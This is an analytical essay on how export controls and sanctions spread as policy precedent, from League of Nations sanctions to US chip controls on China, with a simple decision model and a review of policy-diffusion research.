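# Policy precedent and the spread of technology export controls

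## What export controls are and what counts as a precedent

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. Governments apply such rules to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, some chemicals and fast computer chips. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round the ban (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The United States rarely controlled exports outside wartime until the 1940s, but has done so continuously since. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) lists three practical aims of US controls: to stop certain foreigners from acquiring an item,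 to stop certain people from exporting it, and to signal disapproval of a foreign government's actions.

Export controls have often followed similar earlier ones. The earlier control may have helped cause the later one, or governments may have adopted both in response to the same threat. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how export controls work.

### One export, step by step

Suppose an American firm wants to sell AI chips to a data-centre company in China. Its compliance staff first check the Commerce Control List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports. Each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control, such as national security or regional stability. Since 2023, the numerical criteria in the description of advanced chips have included total processing performance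 (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

The staff check the destination next, because the same item may need a licence for one country but not another. Technology for the hot section of jet engines, for example, needs a licence for every country except Canada. Then they check the buyer and the purpose. Nearly everything of American origin falls under the export regulations to some degree, and BIS can refuse a licence even for an item that is not on the control list if it is bound for a military use or for an organisation involved in weapons proliferation.

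The best-known tool for controlling buyers is the Entity List, an American list of foreign organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which is often refused. A listing covers only the organisations it names, so companies may be able to avoid it by restructuring. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed partnerships with American suppliers. A listing also does not end all trade. For SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, BIS restricted technology for chips below the 10-nanometre generation, while technology for 14 nanometres and above needed no licence.

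The effect of listing a company depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles licence applications. According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for listed companies, mostly for SMIC and Huawei, while BIS granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The comparison favours the administration that made it, because it sets a full presidential term against nine months, but the gap is large enough to suggest that officials can turn a listing into a near-embargo without changing the published rule. They can also act on one firm at a time through an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement on a named company without publishing a general rule. Makers of chip-design software received such letters in May 2025.

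If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the firm applies for one. BIS has nine days to approve the application, refuse it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. The departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to make a recommendation, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting department can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a board of cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. The interagency process must finish within 90 days, although some requests for information pause the count and the president has no deadline.

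BIS must state the legal basis for a refusal and the changes that would lead it to reconsider. The exporter can appeal, for example on the ground of foreign availability, meaning that a non-American supplier offers a comparable item in sufficient quantity. This ground reflects a weakness of any control that one country imposes alone: suppliers in third countries can replace the restricted exporter's lost sales, which is known as backfill. Shipping without a licence is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and companies can face large fines. In 2025, BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on the software firm Cadence for exports to listed parties in China.

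Most applicants get their licence. In fiscal 2023 BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications, approved 85% of them and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In 2025 the average was 62 days over roughly 30,500 applications, by the bureau's own figures. Exporters of advanced technology report much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, 56% of respondents reported average waits of more than 180 days. The survey is a poor guide to licensing in general because it received only 31 substantive responses, which trade associations helped to gather and about two-thirds of which came from the semiconductor industry. Its more useful finding is that several firms said applications for China seemed to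 sit at the final stage, awaiting guidance from BIS leadership. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) likewise cites reports of routine applications held indefinitely, and links the delays to staff losses. Leaving an application undecided has much the same effect on a sale as refusing it.

### Who decides, and under what law

The United States controls dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which has no expiry date. Earlier statutes did, and Congress repeatedly let them lapse, so presidents ran the system under emergency powers from 1994 until 2018, apart from one ten-month renewal. ECRA lets the president control dual-use exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. It also requires a standing process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" to control, and orders a review of licence requirements for countries under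 an American arms embargo, including China. As Bown points out in *Export Controls* (2020), Congress left the administration to decide which technologies are "emerging and foundational" and what counts as essential to national security. An administration therefore seldom needs a new law to introduce a new control.

China's Ministry of Commerce licenses dual-use exports, including rare earth magnets, which go into motors and many weapons. The ministry also handles import disputes, and in September 2025 it opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips. BIS likewise licenses exports and investigates whether imports threaten national security, the legal step that precedes many of the recent American tariffs.

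Tariffs and export controls are nonetheless different. A tariff is a tax on imports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so American export policy has had to rely on permissions, quotas and bans. In August 2025 BIS blurred this distinction by approving sales to China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the constitutional ban might be relevant, as might a provision of ECRA that bars BIS from charging fees for licences.

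The boundary between export controls and sanctions is less clear. A sanction restricts trade or finance to punish a state, firm or person or to change its conduct. The Treasury Department administers many American sanctions, including financial blacklists. A pure export control is meant only to keep a capability from certain recipients, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Actual measures mix the two. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 over alleged past violations of sanctions law involving Iran, but the listing also threatened the company's supply of American chips and software.

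### The chip supply chain

Many of the recent controls concern semiconductors, which pass through several companies and countries before they reach a buyer. A firm such as Nvidia designs the chip using electronic design automation software from suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence. A foundry then fabricates it by depositing, patterning and etching layers of material on a silicon wafer. For the most advanced designs, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Other firms make the memory that sits beside an AI processor, and others package and test the finished part. Some of these stages are chokepoints, meaning that so few suppliers hold them that their governments can cut others off. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the United States and a small group of democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips and of many inputs needed to make them. The narrowest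 chokepoint is equipment, because only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* judges that the Dutch refusal to export these machines should in principle keep China from producing two- and three-nanometre chips. The United States controls what foreign factories export largely through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment.

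### Legal and policy precedent

A policy precedent is an earlier measure that makes a similar later one more likely by changing what officials believe, how much money or effort a measure takes, or what seems acceptable. Unlike a legal precedent, which is a court decision that later courts must follow in similar cases, it does not bind officials, who can abandon it. For example, in January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips and some AI models. In May, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

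Officials revise their beliefs about what export controls can do when they watch one at work. A first measure also makes a second easier to introduce, because it leaves behind classification numbers, legal wording, trained licensing officers and compliance departments inside exporting firms. When BIS tightened its chip thresholds in October 2023, it could amend the controls of October 2022 instead of building a new scheme.

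Changes in what seems acceptable are harder to establish. The Export Control Act of 1949 created the first comprehensive peacetime system of export controls in American history. It was due to expire in 1951, but Congress kept renewing it, largely unchanged, for almost twenty years. Congress may have grown used to a power it had once regarded as exceptional, or it might have renewed the act regardless of precedent because the Korean War had begun in 1950.

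### Four channels of diffusion

A policy can also set a precedent for other governments. Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) contrasts diffusion with a null hypothesis of independence, in which each government responds only to its own circumstances. Similar policies alone are therefore weak evidence of diffusion, because governments in similar circumstances may choose them independently. Gilardi (2016) likewise distinguishes the process of diffusion from convergence, the degree to which policies become more alike.

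Four channels have become standard in this literature.

- Learning: a government changes its beliefs about what works after seeing results elsewhere. Developing countries, for example, were more likely to sign investment treaties in years when such treaties were most strongly associated with inflows of foreign investment.
- Imitation, which Simmons and colleagues call emulation: a government copies a leader or a peer because the policy looks appropriate, without good evidence that it works. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found American cities copying the smoking restrictions of larger cities.
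- Competition: a government responds to rivals for customers or investment. Congress loosened American export controls in 1969 after complaints that European and Japanese firms enjoyed an advantage under their own, milder rules.
- Coercion: a stronger government makes refusal costly. A 1951 law withheld American aid from countries that did not embargo strategic shipments to the Soviet bloc.

The 1969 case shows that competition can spread lenient export controls as easily as strict ones, because a supplier that keeps selling may take customers from one that stops. Governments still use coercion to counter the temptation to keep selling. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that recent American trade agreements require partner countries to align with US controls.

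Each channel should leave different evidence. If governments learn from one another, measurable success in one country should predict adoption in others. If they compete, the moves of their commercial rivals should matter most. To establish coercion, researchers have to identify the powerful government, show that it wanted the policy and trace how it applied pressure. For imitation, they look for the influence of shared culture or professional networks after allowing for the other three channels. The categories overlap somewhat, as Simmons and colleagues concede, and Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, call them a "patchy set".

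Governments can also learn the wrong lesson. Simmons and colleagues summarise a study of public-sector job cuts in which Lee and Strang found that rich countries gave great weight to evidence that cuts had helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors had helped it.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1949 | US Export Control Act; the United States and its allies form CoCom to coordinate controls on the Soviet bloc |
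| 1969 | US Export Administration Act loosens controls |
| 1994 | CoCom dissolves |
| 1996 | Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser and voluntary successor |
| April 2018 | US denial order against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE |
| August 2018 | Export Control Reform Act |
| May 2019 | Huawei joins the Entity List |
| May 2020 | US extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei |
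| February 2022 | US and allied controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine |
| October 2022 | US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands tighten controls on chipmaking equipment |
| July 2023 | China announces licensing of gallium and germanium exports |
| October 2023 | US tightens its chip thresholds |
| December 2024 | US adds high-bandwidth memory and 140 Entity List entries |
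| January 2025 | US issues the AI Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20; China requires licences for several rare earths |
| May 2025 | US announces the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | US approves H20 sales to China |

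## How an apparent success makes the next restriction more likely

An export control that visibly hurts its target can make officials more confident in such controls and make the next one easier to impose. Both can happen even if the first control achieved nothing lasting. A simple decision rule helps distinguish the two effects.

### A decision rule

Suppose that an official restricts exports whenever

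p × B > C + F

Here p is the official's estimate of the probability that the control will have a lasting effect, B is the benefit if it does, C is the running cost and F is the one-off cost. Running costs include lost sales, licensing work and friction with allies. One-off costs include drafting the law, training staff and collecting data on who supplies whom.

A first control can raise p if the target suffers visible harm. It can also remove F, which officials have already incurred, and lower political resistance. Some of that resistance is over whether the government should have such a power at all. Legislators and exporters mostly argue about that once, so it belongs in F. Complaints about lost sales recur with each new control, so they belong in C. A first control may even make these complaints stronger, since an exporter that has lost one market has more reason to defend the next.

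Let B = 10, C = 4 and F = 1. The official then needs p to exceed 0.5 before introducing a first control, but only 0.4 before introducing another. Suppose p starts at 0.3, which is too low for a first control, but the government introduces one for another reason, such as Huawei's alleged sanctions violations. The control takes effect, and the target visibly suffers.

How far should this change the official's mind? Assume that early harm appears with probability 0.9 if the control will have a lasting effect and 0.6 if it will not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

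p = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

This is just short of 0.4, so the official does not restrict again. A second official starts from the same 0.3 but thinks that a control without lasting effect would cause early harm only 20% of the time. For this official,

p = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

and the answer is to restrict again. The two officials saw the same event and made no error in arithmetic. They disagree only about how often a control that will eventually fail looks good at first.

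Removing F matters for officials whose views lie between these two. An official who still faced F would restrict again only if they put the disputed probability below about 0.39, but without F that threshold rises to about 0.58. An official who puts the probability at 0.5 would therefore introduce the second control only because the first had already covered the set-up cost.

Overconfidence does little harm in this example, because at p = 0.39 the second control loses only 0.1 on average. It does more harm when the next control is broader. If C rises to 6, the overconfident official still expects a gain of about 0.6, while the better estimate is a loss of 2.1.

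Learning from early harm is sometimes justified, though. A careful official who saw it in two independent cases would reach p = 0.49 and restrict. Two controls on the same company in the same year are not independent. Seeing no early harm would change the official's estimate much more than seeing it, because it would cut p from 0.3 to about 0.1.

All these numbers are invented. The historical record of sanctions gives a better idea of where p should start.

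### Early harm, late adaptation and analogy

Export controls that eventually fail can look successful at first because they hurt a company before it has time to adapt, and officials may underrate how often this happens. A company that loses a key supplier may delay products or cut production within months, and its losses show up in sales figures and in the news. Finding new suppliers, redesigning products and building factories can take years, and the company has good reason to keep quiet about its progress. An official deciding on the next control after one year will see the harm but not much of the adaptation.

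The bias can also lead officials to give up on a control that would have worked. For example, a ban on factory equipment may do little visible damage until the target needs to expand or replace its machines.

Politics is slow to correct either mistake. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, points out that long lags and complicated causal chains separate political actions from their results, and that politics has no equivalent of a price to signal that something is going wrong. In these conditions, people tend to absorb information that confirms what they already believe and filter out the rest. Pierson is writing about politics in general, but export controls fit the description well because their important results come late and rival explanations for them are always available.

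Officials tend to ask which earlier case the present one resembles, and seldom calculate probabilities. The case they pick largely determines the evidence they consider. The classic study is Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), on the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. Many of President Johnson's advisers compared Vietnam with Korea, where American intervention had preserved the South. The comparison suggested that intervention would succeed and that provoking China would be dangerous. George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred the comparison with France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but persuaded few colleagues.

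Sceptics object that officials decide first and find an analogy afterwards. Khong replies that officials used these comparisons in private as well as in public, and that the Korean one helps to explain why they chose gradual escalation over the harsher options available. The same standard is useful for export controls. An earlier control may have had no influence if officials merely mention it when they defend a new one. The case for influence is stronger if they copied its particular features, including ones that suit the new target badly.

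Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argues that decision-makers pay more attention to what happened than to why. They may therefore repeat a policy that came before a success without asking whether it caused the success or whether the same conditions still hold. For example, the effect of a control on a company that depends on a single foreign supplier is a poor guide to how a control would affect a company with several.

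Simmons and colleagues describe an "availability heuristic", by which people who cannot gather every relevant case judge from the ones that come to mind. One famous company in visible trouble may then influence policymakers more than a dozen forgotten controls that did little. Governments that learn from each other also risk herding. If a second government copies the first without examining the results, and a third treats both adoptions as evidence that the policy works, the third has counted one judgement twice.

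### What the diffusion studies found

The main statistical studies of policy diffusion cover policies that many governments could adopt, such as tax reforms and smoking bans. They show how researchers detect learning and how often they find it, but they cannot show that officials learn from export controls.

Simmons and colleagues introduced a set of four studies that tested the channels of diffusion against one another. Competition was the best-supported explanation for the spread of economic policy. Developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties when their closest rivals for trade and investment had signed them, while a shared region, language or colonial history made no detectable difference. Duane Swank likewise attributed the spread of the 1986 American tax reform mainly to competition for investment. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward, who studied the spread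 of democracy, gave most weight to the power of pro-democracy groups in neighbouring countries. Learning had a clear role in the study of public-sector job cuts and a smaller one in the treaty study, so it is a poor default explanation for why one government follows another.

Shipan and Volden tried to measure all four channels at once. They followed the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each one restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants or limited young people's access to cigarettes. When the share of a state's population living under similar local laws rose by ten percentage points, the odds that another city in the state would adopt such a law rose by 49%, which Shipan and Volden treat as learning. They treat following the nearest larger neighbour as imitation, and a city was three times as likely to adopt a law if that neighbour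 already had it.

The two measures overlap, because a city can also learn from a larger neighbour. When Shipan and Volden included all the channels in one model, the learning effect fell to about 38% and the imitation effect to about 1.6 times the odds. When they tested the influence of laws passed at least two years earlier, the imitation estimate dropped by nearly half and the learning estimate by less than a quarter. This makes sense if a city that wants to look like its neighbour copies it quickly or not at all, while information about results stays useful.

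Shipan and Volden measured the opportunity to learn, meaning how many people already lived under smoking restrictions, rather than whether the restrictions succeeded. They defend this choice by noting that cities rarely repealed the restrictions and that later research found them effective. Neither defence necessarily applies to export controls. The number of governments that have adopted a control is weak evidence that it works if most of them adopted it under pressure or before the results were known.

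Gilardi (2010), in *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, did measure results. He examined cuts in unemployment benefits in 18 rich countries, pairing each country with every other and asking whether one made a cut after the other had done so. For the country that cut first, he recorded what happened to unemployment and what happened to the governing party's vote. Neither result had a clear effect on average. The effects appeared only when he took into account which parties governed the country that might follow:

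- Governments wholly of the left were about seven percentage points more likely to follow when unemployment had fallen in the other country.
- Governments wholly of the right did not respond to the unemployment figures, but were about four points more likely to follow when the other country's governing party had done well at the polls.

Gilardi's explanation is that right-wing governments already believed that cuts reduce unemployment, so their question was whether cuts would lose them votes. He could not observe beliefs directly, so he assumed that they followed party lines. When he counts only cuts larger than 0.75 points in the share of former pay that benefits replace, the unemployment result disappears but the electoral result remains. The evidence that governments learn about a policy's practical effects is thus weaker than the evidence that they learn about its electoral effects.

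This suggests that officials may judge the success of an export control differently. One who already favours restriction might care less about whether the first control slowed the target's technology than about whether it was popular or provoked retaliation. Such an official could restrict again even if the first control achieved nothing abroad. Gilardi also shows that rational people can disagree about the same evidence if they began with different beliefs, a pattern he compares to confirmation bias. More data on the effects of controls would therefore narrow disagreements among officials but might not end them.

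### Path dependence

A first control can make a second more likely even if nobody learns anything about whether controls work. Social scientists call this path dependence. Some use the term for any case in which earlier events affect later ones, but Pierson restricts it to processes in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely. He illustrates the idea with an urn holding one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

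The chance of drawing red is one half at first. After one red draw it is two thirds, and after two it is three quarters. Early draws therefore matter far more than later ones. The mix in the urn eventually settles, but nobody can predict where between almost entirely red and almost entirely black. If red stands for restricting exports and black for some other response, such as subsidising domestic industry, a government could come to rely on restriction because of chance in its first few decisions.

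Pierson takes four sources of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied why some technologies beat others.

- Set-up costs: people who have paid a large fixed cost want to keep using what they bought. This is F in the decision rule.
- Learning effects: people get better at using a tool with practice. Licensing officers who have run one control will probably run the next one more cheaply, which lowers C.
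- Coordination effects: a tool becomes more useful as others adopt it. A control does more damage when other suppliers join it, which can raise p.
- Adaptive expectations: people back the option they expect to prevail. An exporter that expects more controls may redesign its products for them, and then has less reason to oppose them.

"Learning" in this list means learning how to operate a control, not whether it works. An agency could become very good at running a control that has no lasting effect.

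The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that path dependence often locks people into bad choices that they could have avoided. They argue that investors can profit by backing a better technology, so markets tend to find it. Pierson replies that this correction is much weaker in politics. Government bodies rarely face competitors that could take over their work, politicians have short time horizons, and most political institutions make existing rules hard to change.

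His reply is persuasive about the law and staff behind export controls, which tend to outlast particular governments, but less persuasive about individual controls. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, did not survive a change of president, although officials had already done the work of writing it. Work already done makes the next control easier to introduce, but a new administration can still decide that B is too small or C too large.

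### Three rival explanations

A government that introduces several similar controls in a row may have learned from the first one, but there are other possible causes. The threat may have grown, people may have found ways around the first control, or the agency in charge may simply have kept issuing controls. Each cause would change a different part of the government's decision rule and should leave different evidence.

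| Explanation | Change in the decision rule | What the next control follows | What it covers | Response to visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from apparent success | p rises | News of harm to the target | New targets or technologies | Fewer similar controls |
| Growing threat | B rises | A hostile act or military advance | Whatever the threat involves | Continued action, perhaps with other tools |
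| Repair of a leak | p rises only if officials close the gap | Evidence of evasion or backfill | The same target and technology | More controls of the same kind |
| Bureaucratic momentum | F has gone and C may fall | New staff, budgets or routine reviews | Whatever existing rules can easily reach | Little change |

A growing threat can produce both the first control and the second without any change in the official's belief about whether controls work. In the worked example, if p stays at 0.3, the official introduces a first control once B passes 16.7 and will introduce another as long as B stays above 13.3. To rule this out, researchers need cases in which the threat stayed about the same while the news about results changed, or governments that faced a similar threat but had seen different results. Shipan and Volden dealt with the equivalent problem by allowing for differences between cities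 in income, education, government spending and other characteristics. A threat is harder to measure than a city's income, and the first control may itself increase the threat, since a rival that loses access to technology can become more hostile.

Similar timing, like similar policies, is weak evidence of diffusion. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter 2008) compares two versions of a model in which governments try policies whose benefits they do not yet know. In one, governments learn only from their own experience; in the other, they also learn from each other. The two versions produce such similar results that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Researchers therefore have to show that a government reacted to a specific result abroad.

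A repair is a second control that follows the first one's failure, rather than its apparent success as in the usual account. A company on the Entity List may buy through a subsidiary, or a chip designer may make a product that falls just below a threshold, and officials then extend the rule. The best clue to whether a new control is a repair is what it covers. It looks like a repair if it closes a known route for the same buyer, but not if it applies an old method to a different country, where the first control had no gap to close.

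Officials can still repair a control and learn from it at the same time. Those who extend a leaking control must believe it would work without the leak, and they may believe this because the control hurt its target at first. Simmons and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who argues that most learning in foreign policy concerns tactics and that leaders question their basic assumptions only after tactical fixes have failed repeatedly. If he is right, a failing control will often lead to several more controls before anyone asks whether to restrict exports at all.

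Bureaucratic momentum is a form of policy precedent, since the first control makes the second easier to impose, but it does not involve learning whether controls work. An agency with trained staff, a budget and an existing list may keep adding names because that is its job. If so, the number of new controls should depend largely on staff and money, and little on results. Researchers could test this by comparing agencies that use different tools for the same problem, or by studying what happens when an agency loses staff. Internal memos would also help if officials wrote them before the decision and not to defend it.

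Decisions to abandon a policy are a better test of whether governments learn from results, because momentum alone would not lead an agency to stop. *Failures*, an article on welfare policy in the American states, reports that a state was much more likely to drop a failing policy if it had already failed in another state. The effect was stronger when the two states were ideologically similar and when the state considering the change had a more professional legislature. For export controls, the equivalent evidence would be a case in which a government dropped or narrowed a control after seeing a similar one fail elsewhere, even though the threat remained and the agency still had the staff to enforce the control.

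## What the record of sanctions and export bans shows

Governments imposed sanctions for decades before anyone restricted exports of advanced chips, so the history of sanctions includes many more cases in which an apparent success was followed by another attempt. It also includes many failures, which matter just as much here because a government that learns from results should react to both.

### The League of Nations

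Modern sanctions owe much to the belief, probably mistaken, that the Allied blockade of Germany and its partners won the First World War. Hunger caused by the blockade helped to kill 300,000 to 400,000 people in Germany alone. *The Economic Weapon* (Schaefer, Coates and colleagues, 2022), a forum of historians on Nicholas Mulder's book of that name, describes how officials on both sides then convinced themselves that the blockade had brought victory. Mulder thinks they were wrong. The victors built the idea into the League of Nations, which they founded to keep the peace. Article 16 of its covenant made economic isolation the main penalty for a member that went to war in breach of the rules.

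The League's first results seemed to confirm the belief. In 1921 it threatened to blockade Yugoslavia, whose forces had entered northern Albania, and the incursion ended. A similar warning in 1925 stopped a border war between Greece and Bulgaria. Mulder (2022), in *The economic weapon*, counts both threats as successes, and *The League of Nations Economic Sanctions* (2014) also describes the first as one. But the League never had to carry out either threat, so nobody found out how long an embargo would take to work, how the target would adapt or whether all the members would keep to it. Both targets were also small states that could back down without losing much.

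Officials also had evidence that sanctions could fail. The Allies had failed to undermine the Bolsheviks by blockading Russia, and in 1923 the League did not stop Italy from occupying the Greek island of Corfu. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, points out that the United States never joined the League, which made it hard to isolate Italy's economy. Officials could have seen from these cases that pressure had worked on small states and failed on large ones. Coates writes in the historians' forum that the failures did little to weaken confidence in sanctions.

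Mulder offers one reason in an interview, Bashir's *The Rise of Sanctions as a Tool of Modern War* (2023). Britain imported much of its food, and many Britons feared famine in a major war. British supporters of sanctions therefore expected other societies to give in to pressure that would have been intolerable at home. They were right about the Balkans in the 1920s, but had little reason to expect the same of a dictatorship seeking an empire.

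Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 despite the threat of sanctions. League members still thought limited sanctions had a fair chance of success, according to *Sanctions and Security* (Baer 1973). Fifty-two countries joined the embargo. They stopped lending to Italy, stopped selling it arms and several key commodities, and refused to buy its exports. This last measure was the most important, because it was meant to drain Italy's foreign reserves until the war became too expensive.

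Mussolini had prepared for sanctions by stockpiling raw materials and controlling the movement of capital. His government also asked Italian women to donate their gold jewellery, which it melted down. His army used poison gas to break Ethiopian resistance and took Addis Ababa in May 1936, before the money ran out.

The League discussed an oil embargo but never imposed one. An embargo might have achieved little, since the United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil and its neutrality law prevented President Roosevelt from joining. American oil shipments to Italy rose fivefold, according to Brandon University's *Collective failure*, which makes this an early example of backfill. *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* concludes that an oil embargo by the League alone would have failed.

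The League's successes in the 1920s help to explain why it was willing to try sanctions on Italy, but not its choice of measures. In the earlier cases it had threatened a blockade. Mulder explains that Britain and France agreed on milder measures in 1935 because they feared war with Italy and still hoped for a settlement. The covenant also called for some response, whether or not officials expected it to work.

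Despite the failure of the League of Nations' sanctions, the United Nations Charter of 1945 again provided for sanctions, this time as a step before military force. This would be hard to explain if governments simply repeated what had worked and dropped what had not. It makes more sense as an attempt to fix sanctions rather than abandon them, since the UN's founders could blame the failure on the League's missing members and lack of military backing.

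Mulder's doctoral thesis, also called *The Economic Weapon* (Mulder 2019), argues that the threat of sanctions encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan to become more self-sufficient and hastened their attempts to overturn the international order. Hitler reportedly told a Swiss diplomat that he needed Ukraine so that nobody could starve Germany again.

### From Iran to Russia

The financial sanctions on Iran are a more recent apparent success, and the United States faced a new crisis almost as soon as they seemed to have worked. In 2010 Congress threatened to shut out of the American banking system any foreign bank that did significant business with blacklisted Iranian banks. Payments in dollars generally pass through American banks, so a foreign bank had to choose between its Iranian customers and its ability to make dollar payments. Congress extended the threat to dealings with Iran's central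 bank at the end of 2011. In 2012 the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected the Iranian banks that the European Union had sanctioned.

Iran's oil exports roughly halved and its currency collapsed. In 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to seek relief from sanctions. Iran signed an interim nuclear agreement that November and a full one in July 2015, accepting limits on its nuclear programme in return for the lifting of many sanctions.

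Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, four months after the interim agreement with Iran. By then, American officials knew that Iran had agreed to negotiate, but not what it would finally concede. They already had trained staff and legal templates, and banks around the world had built compliance departments to avoid American penalties. Under the decision rule, the Iran campaign had raised p and reduced how much of F remained.

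US officials adapted their Iran sanctions for Russia, which had an economy several times larger than Iran's and supplied gas that European countries relied on. In July 2014 the United States left Russia's central bank and most of its oil trade alone, but stopped Americans from providing new long-term finance to certain large banks and energy companies. It soon also restricted the export of technology for Arctic, deepwater and shale oil projects. These choices suggest that officials had learned from the Iran sanctions that access to finance was a source of power, and had considered how Russia differed from Iran.

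The Iranian precedent probably influenced the form of the sanctions on Russia more than the decision to impose them, since the annexation of Crimea would have provoked some response anyway. The European Union adopted its own restrictions on Russian finance, arms and oil technology only after a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. For Europe at least, a growing threat explains the timing better than news from Iran does.

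Later research gives some support to the preference for financial pressure. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) cites a study which found that targets were more likely to comply with financial sanctions than with trade sanctions. But Russia did not give up Crimea after the 2014 sanctions. Their defenders say the sanctions discouraged Russia from taking more of Ukraine at the time, which is difficult to test. Mulder notes that Putin's government spent the following years preparing for further economic pressure, much as Mussolini had done. When Russia launched its full invasion in 2022, Western governments responded with much broader sanctions and export controls.

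### How often sanctions succeed

Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from about 4% to 56%, so a government relying on the historical record has to choose among them. Most of the gap comes from differences in what researchers count as a sanction and as a success.

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed is by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They scored each case from one to four on how far the target did what the sender wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. A case could qualify with two threes, even if the target conceded only part of what the sender wanted and other pressures also mattered. *Sanctions Effectiveness*, a set of university course notes, gives the success rate as 36% in the 1985 edition of their book and 34% in later ones.

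In 1997, Robert Pape re-examined the 115 cases in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, which lists 40 successes, and accepted only five. He required that the target concede a significant part of the demand and that no other explanation for the concession be more convincing. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to the direct or indirect use of force and found that in eight the target had not made the concession. He excluded six as trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions by his definition, and judged three impossible to determine.

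Pape's main objection is a good one, because a country's giving in after an invasion is little evidence that the earlier embargo worked. But his standard excludes sanctions that helped alongside other pressures. Governments rarely use sanctions alone in a serious dispute, so sanctions could often be useful and still almost never meet his standard.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a much wider range of cases. Its dataset, TIES, holds 1,412 cases, of which 567 never went beyond a threat and 672 were purely about trade. It records whether the target gave in, but the outcome categories do not require evidence that the sanctions were the reason. For 388 cases, the dispute was still going on or the researchers could not establish how it ended.

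| Count | What counts as success | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | Combined score of nine or more | Varies by edition | 34–36% |
| Pape | Significant concession with no better explanation | 115 | 4% |
| TIES, strict | Target gives in partly or fully; unknown outcomes count as failures | 1,412 | 27% |
| TIES, strict | The same, leaving out unknown outcomes | 1,024 | 38% |
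| TIES, broad | Negotiated settlements also count; unknown outcomes count as failures | 1,412 | 41% |
| TIES, broad | The same, leaving out unknown outcomes | 1,024 | 56% |

The highest figure overstates success because it includes settlements in which the sender may have conceded as much as the target, and excludes long-running disputes that have not yet produced results.

Counting threats is easier to justify, because a target that expects sanctions to hurt may give in before they start. Sanctions therefore tend to be imposed on targets that have already decided to hold out, and a researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will underestimate what the policy achieves. In TIES, 262 of the 576 successes on the broad definition came at the threat stage. The remaining 314 are 37% of the 845 cases in which sanctions went ahead, close to the estimate by Hufbauer and his colleagues. The similarity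 may be partly a coincidence, since TIES includes so many trade disputes.

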